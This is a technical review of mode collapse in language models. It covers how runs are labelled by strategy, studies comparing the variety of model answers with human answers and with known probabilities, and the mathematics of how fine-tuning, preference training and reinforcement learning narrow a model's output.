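The argument score compares runs step by step, which Yagubyan acknowledges is a flaw. Suppose one run checks the calendar and then makes exactly the same three calls as another run. Their tool sequences score 0.75, but their argument score is 0 because the extra call puts every comparison one step out of line.

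None of these scores measures strategy directly. A coding agent may edit a file, run the tests and edit again whatever its approach, so two runs with different strategies can have identical tool sequences. Conversely, if one run looks up a contact and then checks a calendar, and another does so in the opposite order, their tool sequences score 0 even though the difference hardly matters.

### How labelling changes the result

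Someone therefore has to decide which runs share a strategy, and this decision can matter more than the choice of formula. Here are the same 20 runs under different rules:

| Rule | Counts | Collision probability | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching or anything else | 12, 8 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Original labels | 12, 5, 2, 1 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Caching split into memory and disk | 6, 6, 5, 2, 1 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
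| Original labels, successful runs only | 12, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

How finely strategies are categorized should depend on the question. Someone who wants to know why so many runs chose caching can count memory and disk caching together, but an engineer worried about full disks needs to separate them. Researchers can get almost any result by merging or splitting categories, so their rules for doing so are more convincing if they write them down before counting.

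Researchers can also measure how similar outputs are instead of sorting them into categories. Skobelev and colleagues did this for computer programs, because complete programs almost never match exactly. They removed comments, standardised variable names and counted the changes needed to turn one program's structure into another's. This avoids having to decide where one strategy ends and another begins, but two programs with similar structures may still use different ideas.

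Labelling errors can also make runs look more alike than they are. Suppose an automatic judge is wrong about 21% of pairs, the error rate of the NoveltyBench classifier on its test set, and is equally likely to be wrong about matching and non-matching pairs. If every run used a different strategy, the judge would still report that 21% of pairs match, which implies fewer than five effective strategies. Having two people separately label some of the runs, without knowing which model produced them, gives some idea of the size of this error.

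The last row of the table assumes that six runs failed: four of the five that rewrote the loop and both that split the work. Leaving them out makes the agent look much more uniform. A measure of what the agent tends to try should include failed runs, because the agent chose a strategy before it failed, but a measure of how many working solutions a user can expect should exclude them. A run that crashed before the agent chose anything has no strategy, and putting all such runs in a category called "failed" would treat them as if they had made the same choice.

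Karouzos and colleagues report variety for all answers and for correct answers only, because a model that makes fewer mistakes loses the variety that came from making different mistakes. On a test of following instructions, about 83% of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers, compared with 38% on short programming problems.

Even a well-measured collision probability can't show mode collapse without a reference for comparison. If human programmers given the same task had a collision probability of 0.35, the agent's 0.41 would be unremarkable. If theirs were 0.10, the agent's runs would match each other about four times as often as the programmers' solutions. The comparison is fair only if the same rules apply to both groups and each calculation covers one task at a time. If an agent always used the same strategy within a task, but a different one for each of ten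 tasks, pooling the runs would make it appear to have ten effective strategies.

The human baseline also depends on who answers. NoveltyBench's human answers came from eight of its own researchers, all at the same institution, who describe the result as a rough lower bound on human variety. A model less varied than those eight people is probably even further below the general population.

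## How narrow are language models when asked the same thing again?

When someone repeats an open-ended question, language models usually give less varied answers than people do. The gap depends heavily on the question and the measure, and in some tests models' answers vary more than people's.

### Early reports and a mistaken cause

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture, described mode collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and compared it with davinci, an older base model. On many prompts, text-davinci-002 put most of its probability on a few continuations, while davinci spread its probability widely. The answers that text-davinci-002 repeated differed from prompt to prompt. Janus contrasted this with a model trained to write cheerful text, whose stories drifted towards wedding parties almost wherever they began.

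The post's original title attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the language model for answers the second model scores highly. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so the post's observations were still valid but were no longer evidence against RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a slightly different method with the same human feedback data. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers, than in models trained with RLHF. Some RLHF models were more varied than their base models.

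Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both when it summarised the same text repeatedly and when it summarised different texts. But RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

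### Fifty answers to the same question

The best-known recent study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), is much larger. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, a common setting that excludes some unusual continuations.

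The researchers turned the answers into embeddings and, for each model and question, averaged the similarity of every pair of answers. Across the 25 models they report in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at a temperature of 2 and with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8.

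Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a set of phone cases. *The One-Word Census* (2026) looks for this kind of agreement across 105 models. Models may agree with each other for different reasons than a single model repeats itself.

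Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. The researchers took the original answers to 50 of the questions and compared only those that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Among all same-question pairs, 61.2% had exceeded 0.8, so some of the repetition is real, but a similarity of 0.8 is much less remarkable than the random pairs made it seem. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

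The two groups also disagree about the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main kinds of answer, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only about 3% mentioned weaving, with a long tail of rarer comparisons. They also gave the request to 15 newer models. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so two of these answers drawn at random would match at least 72% of the time.

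That is a very high rate of agreement, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models have collapsed or are reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

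*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people answering the same prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from people. The gap between models and people was statistically significant for 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. This human baseline makes the result better evidence of mode collapse than a high similarity score alone. Some of the gap may still come from style, because all of one model's answers share a tone and layout, while each person writes differently.

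### Counting different answers

Counting distinct answers partly avoids the problem of style. For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations. They counted two answers as different if a reader of one would benefit from reading the other. All nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini line averaged fewer than three different answers in ten.

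The table shows some of the results, from most to least varied. The combined score, out of 10, is higher when answers are both good and new. B stands for billions of weights.

| Model | Different answers in ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
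| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Smaller models generally gave more varied answers, though the largest Llama model's answers were more varied than the 70B Llama's. The smallest Llama gave the widest variety of answers of any model tested, but so many were poor that its combined score for variety and quality was lower than the 70B model's. The small Gemma model had the highest combined score.

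On the 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, their own eight answers were more varied than those of most of the models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact scores are out of date, but newer models were still repetitive in Schaeffer and colleagues' test. The newer models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original Hivemind study.

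A model that gives the same answer ten times may still be able to give others. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Poems in common forms on common subjects were often repetitive, but the models also produced novel ones when sampled at this scale, and for especially rare or unusual requests their variety approached that of people. The paper calls this laziness rather than collapse. It is still mode collapse by the definition used here, because the range of outputs users usually get is too narrow, but the missing variety can be recovered. Harrington and colleagues found much the same in image generators.

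### Random numbers and games

For some tasks, the reference distribution is known without collecting any data. If someone asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, each of the eleven numbers should come up equally often. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) gave this request to the base model Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it, at both 8 billion and 70 billion weights, until each model had given 1,500 valid answers.

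The base models did not spread their answers perfectly evenly, and 7 was already their most common answer. On a standard statistical measure, the post-trained versions deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much or more. Llama-Instruct, the version Meta released as its assistant, answered 7 most of the time. Because every version started from the same base model, this comparison shows more clearly than the Hivemind study that post-training reduced the variety of answers.

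When the models were asked for ten numbers in a single reply, the numbers were spread more evenly, because the post-trained models rarely repeated one. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. A model that can read its earlier answers can thus avoid them, sometimes more than random draws would, but separate runs have no earlier answers to read. NoveltyBench found a more useful version of the same effect, in which models gave more varied answers when the earlier ones stayed in the conversation and the user asked for something different.

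West and Potts also had the models play games in which predictable players lose. Their opponent, a program, could read the probability of each possible move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. In rock paper scissors, a perfectly random player would break even. In hide and seek, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched one, so a random player would win six rounds in seven. The scores below, for the 70-billion-weight models, are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

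| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Trained only on example answers | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

A preference for one kind of joke may be harmless, but a lack of variety directly hurts a model's play in competitive games. Llama-Instruct won only 31% of its hide-and-seek rounds, compared with about 86% for a random player. In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

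In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original but tended to find those of post-trained models more pleasant.

### Where models vary as much as people, or more

Skobelev and colleagues compared people with four small models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. For the surveys, they gave each model a description of a demographic group, a question and the possible answers, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with the responses of at least 60 people from that group. Three of the models were too narrow on all three surveys, while the smaller Qwen model was closest to the human level.

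On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote less varied solutions than the human programmers, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The larger Qwen model therefore showed mode collapse on surveys but not on code.

The result for code needs some caution. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Programs can be wrong in many ways, so errors may account for some of the extra variety. In addition, the measure compares the structure of programs, and programs with different structures can use the same method.

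Training the four models further on human answers brought their variety close to the human level. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. But a small amount of training could make a model more repetitive. On one survey, the smaller Qwen model became more than twice as repetitive as people before it recovered. Further training can therefore correct a model's lack of variety, at least when the human distribution of answers is known and there are plenty of examples.

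*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of emotional responses, also found mixed results. When models answered as people from Mexico or Chile, two of them gave ratings of friendly feelings that varied as much as people's or more. But the models' answers correlated more strongly with each other (0.72) than with people's answers (0.47), so a model's answers can be varied enough and still be the wrong mix.

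The most encouraging evidence concerns factual writing. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models dating from late 2022 to 2025 about 155 topics, including historical events, public figures and general subjects such as democracy. For each topic they used the same 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay. Software split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then trimmed the models' samples so that each covered the same estimated share of the claims its model could produce, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic using an entropy-based version of the measure.

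In every model family except Qwen, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones. The largest gains came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most varied model, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, about 19% more. The real gap is probably larger, because the search results generally covered a smaller share of the claims available from their source than the models' samples did.

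Letting a model read search results before answering added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. Small models were more varied than large ones, as on NoveltyBench. The score counts invented facts the same as real ones, which could explain part of the difference, although Wright and colleagues suggest instead that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

### Why the verdicts differ

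These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wright and colleagues worded each request 200 different ways and counted the claims in long replies, while Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one short request word for word. A newer model can cover more facts about democracy across 200 differently worded requests and still compare time to a river whenever someone asks for a metaphor about time.

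Whether a model's answers are too narrow depends on the reference distribution. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so a model that answered 7 a third of the time would be far too narrow compared with a fair draw but might be close to human answers. Human answers are the right reference for a researcher who wants to simulate people, while a player who wants to win at hide and seek should be compared with the fair draw.

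How narrow a model appears depends just as much on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of the spread of the embeddings more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. Much of the new variety may have been in the wording, even though the instruction would seem to have solved the problem if judged by the embeddings alone.

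Replies that contain several ideas also make variety harder to measure. Of the 750 time metaphors from newer models, 132 came in replies that offered more than one. Counting every metaphor in every reply, which describes what a user might read, gives an effective number of 6.2, again using entropy. Counting only the replies that committed to one metaphor gives 1.9, which is closer to what happens when a model has to choose.

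The evidence that language models give a narrow range of answers is strong for short creative tasks and choices that should be random, because different measures show it, and it holds in comparison with both human answers and known probabilities. The evidence is much weaker for code, which is closer to the work that agents do. Some small models write less varied code than humans, and others write more varied code.

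### From one answer to a long run

An agent makes many choices in a run, so its complete runs can vary more than its single answers do. Suppose that two runs of an agent have a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step as long as they have agreed so far. The chance that they still agree after 50 steps is about 8%, so complete runs of that length would usually differ somewhere, even though the agent would look extremely repetitive in a test of single answers.

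Those differences may not affect the strategy. If an agent settles on a plan in its first reply and keeps to it, its strategies will vary across runs only as much as that first reply does, however much the later steps differ.

Feedback can also make runs converge. Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a program, and half of its runs begin by storing earlier results while the other half begin by rewriting the main loop. If the rewrites always fail the program's tests and those runs then switch to storing results, all the runs end with the same strategy. A study of only the first answers would have reported two equally common strategies.

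None of the tests above measures these effects. NoveltyBench switched off tools and search where it could, and most of the other tests ended with the model's reply. Outside text can matter a lot, since reading web pages raised the variety of claims by about 70% in Wright and colleagues' search results. For an agent, it could either increase or reduce variety. Pages that differ between runs can lead to different approaches, while an error message that every run receives can push them all towards the same solution.

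## Why does training after pretraining narrow a model's output?

Developers want post-training to remove some variety, because a base model's answers include mistakes, rambling and text that ignores the question. Post-training often removes good alternatives too, for reasons that differ between its three usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people like. Finally, many developers use reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks where software can check the answer.

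### Imitating chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller, selected body of text, adjusting the weights to make each token of the examples more probable. This minimises KL(data‖model), the direction of KL divergence that favours covering every peak in the data. A model trained on plenty of varied answers should therefore become about as varied as those answers. Skobelev and colleagues concluded from experiments with human answers that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent bias towards collapse.

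The training examples usually cover only a small part of the range of good answers. A dataset may contain one story for a prompt that could lead to thousands. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that a model with unlimited flexibility would minimise its error by giving that one story every time. Real models don't go this far because similar prompts come with different answers, but a few thousand examples can still make a model repeat a pattern. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno trace a recurring pattern in machine-written fiction, built around the name Elias and lighthouses, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

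Developers also use other language models to write the examples. If one or two models write all of them, the new model learns those models' habits as though they were the whole range of good answers.

### The optimum of preference training

In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's choices scores the language model's answers. A language model that maximised this score alone might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. They maximise

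J = average reward − β × KL(new model‖reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let p(y) be the probability that the new model gives answer y, q(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and R(y) its reward. Written out, the objective is

J = sum of p(y) R(y) − β × sum of p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β):

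J = −β × sum of p(y) log [p(y) / (q(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The products q(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p*(y), and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β × KL(p‖p*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and p* are identical, so the best possible model is p* itself:

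p*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels Z and gives the odds between them, which are the reference odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the new model gives the lower-reward answer about once in 22,000 attempts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43.

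Developers want this if one answer is wrong. But a reward model also gives slightly different scores to two good answers, and the exponential turns a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The gap between the two scores usually represents the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, which is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At a β of 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds that the model gives A rather than B by about 7.4. If the two answers were equally common before training, A now makes up about 88% of the answers, even though 45% of raters preferred B.

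*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000 will almost certainly not appear in ten runs.

The paper also splits the penalty into two parts, which helps to explain why it protects variety so unevenly. One part rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

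H = −sum of p(y) log p(y)

One part of the penalty rewards entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and log N if it chooses evenly among N answers. The other part rewards answers that were already probable under the reference model. A strong penalty therefore preserves the reference model's variety, but it also keeps that model's most probable answers probable.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty and the sizes of the rewards mattered more than the direction of the KL divergence. They analysed both directions and found that either one can allow several peaks or only one. The usual penalty, KL(new‖reference), is the direction that made a single bell curve settle on one of two peaks, and some researchers blamed that direction for the narrowing, as others had for image generators.

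Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its objective has the same optimum as RLHF's, so the same arithmetic applies.

### Equal rewards leave a rare answer rare

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, so the odds between them are the same as in the reference model for any value of β.

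Suppose a coding model solves a problem by caching in 30% of its attempts and by rewriting the main loop in 2%, and gets it wrong in the other 68%. The two solutions are equally good, so each gets a reward of 1, while wrong answers get 0. At a β of 0.1, the optimum is about 93.7% caching, 6.2% loop rewrites and 0.01% wrong answers. Loop rewrites are three times as common as before, but caching is still 15 times as common as they are. Training has removed the variety that came from wrong answers and kept the ratio between the two correct solutions the same.

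Real training can narrow a model's output more than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, provided the format was correct. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

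The formula cannot fully account for this result. It predicts that the original odds between 1 and 2 should survive, and it does not explain why any run would settle on 2. A model that mixes the two numbers earns the same average reward as one that always gives the same number. If chance tilts the model towards one of them during training, the reward does not correct the tilt, a weakness similar to one in GANs.

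*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead add a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the answer is than the good answer in the batch that the model gives most often. For the loop rewrite above, the bonus would be 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27, just enough to make the two solutions equally common. With this bonus, many runs of the number experiment produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the right format.

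The benefit was less clear on open-ended questions. A small chat model averaged 4.0 distinct answers before reward training and 3.9 to 4.0 after two ordinary forms of it. With the bonus, the average was 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the direction of the penalty. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so the improvement could be partly chance. Ordinary reward training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, which suggests that the collapse in the number experiment was an extreme case.

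### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people reward familiar answers as well as good ones, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes might therefore pick the one that sounds more like other jokes.

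To represent this, they use the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how familiar it is, and add it to the reward:

R(y) = true quality + α log q(y) + noise

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces the factor exp(α log q(y)/β), which equals q(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the q(y) already in the formula gives

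p*(y) proportional to q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Any positive bias makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β. The exponent is then 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.6 to 1.6, although no rater thought the first joke was better.

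Cubing the probabilities has the same effect as sampling whole jokes at a temperature of one third. Raising the temperature setting to 3 would not reverse this, because the setting works on one token at a time and also makes nonsense more probable. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Verine and colleagues found that temperature cannot recover the variety that a model loses in training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

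This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of that preference may be deserved. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability. Some of α may therefore reflect real differences in helpfulness.

The estimates also cannot go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With an unconverted α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. Converting α for answers of 100 tokens reduces the exponent to about 1.06. Even an exponent of 1.06 can still matter, because the probabilities of long texts differ enormously. If one 100-token answer's tokens are typically 1.65 times as probable as another's, the bias alone multiplies the odds between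 the two answers by about 17.

Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because a more accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' taste for familiar text more faithfully.

### Checkable answers and the dispute over pass@k

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Human taste doesn't directly affect this reward, but the arithmetic of equal rewards still fully applies because every correct solution receives the same amount.

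Training against such a reward often reduces entropy. In the number experiment, a model that gives 1 and 2 equally often has an entropy of 0.69. At a split of 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.06, and for the runs that produced only one number it was almost 0. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes the same gradual loss of entropy when developers maximise average reward alone. Low entropy can also limit learning, because a model that no longer tries other approaches cannot discover that one of them works better.

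The loss of variety might also reduce the number of problems a model can solve. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. At low k, pass@k measures reliability, while at high k it also counts solutions that the model rarely finds.

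Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues found that base models outperformed models trained on checkable rewards when both had a large number of attempts. Here is how that can happen with two invented problems:

| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
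| Average pass@1 | 16% | 48% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is three times as likely to succeed on a first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each gets 256 attempts. On one reading, reward training mostly makes a model better at problems it could already solve, but makes some harder problems practically impossible for it.

Under the formula for the optimum, every correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong ones, including the answer to problem B, so any loss on that problem must come from the way training works in practice. If training draws eight attempts at a problem with a success rate of 2%, all eight fail about 85% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reward. Meanwhile, updates based on other problems change the same weights and may make the model less likely to use the approach that problem B needs.

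A model can get a high pass@k by guessing rather than reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a pass@1000 of 63%. A varied base model may therefore score higher than the trained model at a high k partly because it guesses more widely. A fairer test would also check the reasoning, or use problems where guessing almost never works, such as writing programs that must pass many tests.

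Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing can matter even with few attempts, though not on every task. They tested Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion weights. On grade-school mathematics, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think, a heavily post-trained version, was right 93% of the time. Yet every version solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so post-training had made the answers more reliable without making many more problems solvable.

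On short programming problems, the Think version solved 87.7% on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct, another post-trained version. After 16 attempts, Instruct was ahead, with 98.2% solved to Think's 95.7%. We can't tell from either comparison what happens after hundreds of attempts, and the mathematics problems were too easy to reveal much about the limits of a model's ability.

Narrow output also weakens majority voting, in which software takes the most common of several answers. On the grade-school problems, voting over 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% but the Think version's by 0.4%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting made every version less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that their answer is right.

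### Which stage loses the most variety?

Olmo 3's developers released copies of the model from each stage of training, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure where variety disappeared. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated the average embedding distance between them. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
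|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, so there was little left for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from these fine-tuned weights, and further fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources restored some of the variety. The Instruct version then lost much more variety during DPO than the Think version did.

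Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect where the loss occurs. That is plausible, especially since new examples partly reversed the loss in Instruct, but the comparison is not a clean test because the two sets of examples differed in content and format as well as in the number of models that wrote them. A firmer test would give the same prompts to two models, then to ten, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each set of responses.

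The RL-Zero versions suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the narrowing. They were trained directly from the base model on checkable rewards, without a KL penalty, and kept 93% of the variety on average. The type of reward made some difference, as a version trained to follow instructions kept 99%, while versions trained on code kept 88%. But these models also improved less. They solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems on a single attempt, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Some of their variety may have survived because training changed them less.

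On the grade-school problems, the Instruct version lost a further 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning, compared with an average of only 5% across the 15 tasks. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a severe loss on the kind of task the model was rewarded for. Agents often work on tasks with checkable results, so the average may be a poor guide to how varied their strategies are.

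Other studies disagree about which stage narrows output most. *The One-Word Census* asked models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and compared training stages in three open model pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift towards the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, the answers to a given question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the TruthfulQA questions.

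Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The census measured how often a model agreed with other models, while Liu measured how much one model repeated itself. Fine-tuning could move a model towards the answers other models give while still leaving it to vary from run to run, and preference training could then make it give the same answer almost every time. *The One-Word Census* cites work by Samanta and colleagues that describes a similar sequence, in which fine-tuning shifts a model onto a pattern already present in the base model and preference training then settles it within that pattern. In the Olmo results, how much each stage contributes also depends on the examples.

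### Is the variety gone, or only absent by default?

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes restoring the missing variety by changing the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A model that always picks its most probable reply would give the same joke every time it was asked for one, but its most probable list of five would contain different jokes.

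Zhang and colleagues tested this method on several models from 2024 and 2025, comparing it with direct requests and with requests for a plain list of five. They scored variety from 0% to 100% using embedding distance.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

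Much of the gain came from asking for a list, even without probabilities. For jokes, the plain list accounted for 28.8 of the 32.5 points. Human raters found the jokes in the plain list nearly as varied as those with probabilities (2.93 against 3.01 on a four-point scale). Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones.

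These results conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. But they tested only one such change: stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering. This made the models less accurate and did not restore variety on most tasks. The test shows that the reasoning format did not cause the narrowing, but it does not show that every prompt would fail.

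Separate runs of an agent may still converge if each one lists five varied plans and follows the first, so something has to pick among the plans at random. Zhang and colleagues used random selection in simulated conversations about giving to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and the software picked one, either with equal chances or using the probabilities the model had written for them. The simulated donations were more like those in real conversations than when the model wrote a single reply each turn.

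*Forty Shades of Blue* tries to restore variety through further training. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, each assigned by an instruction such as "You are role 3". An answer that meets a minimum standard of quality earns a bonus for differing from the answer most similar to it. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades across its roles, compared with 18 before this training.

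The extra training may have taught the model to produce some of the 40 shades, so they may not all have been available before. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points, which shows that a model can be varied without becoming worse. Leaving out the role brings back the model's standard behaviour, so runs gain this variety only if they are given different roles.

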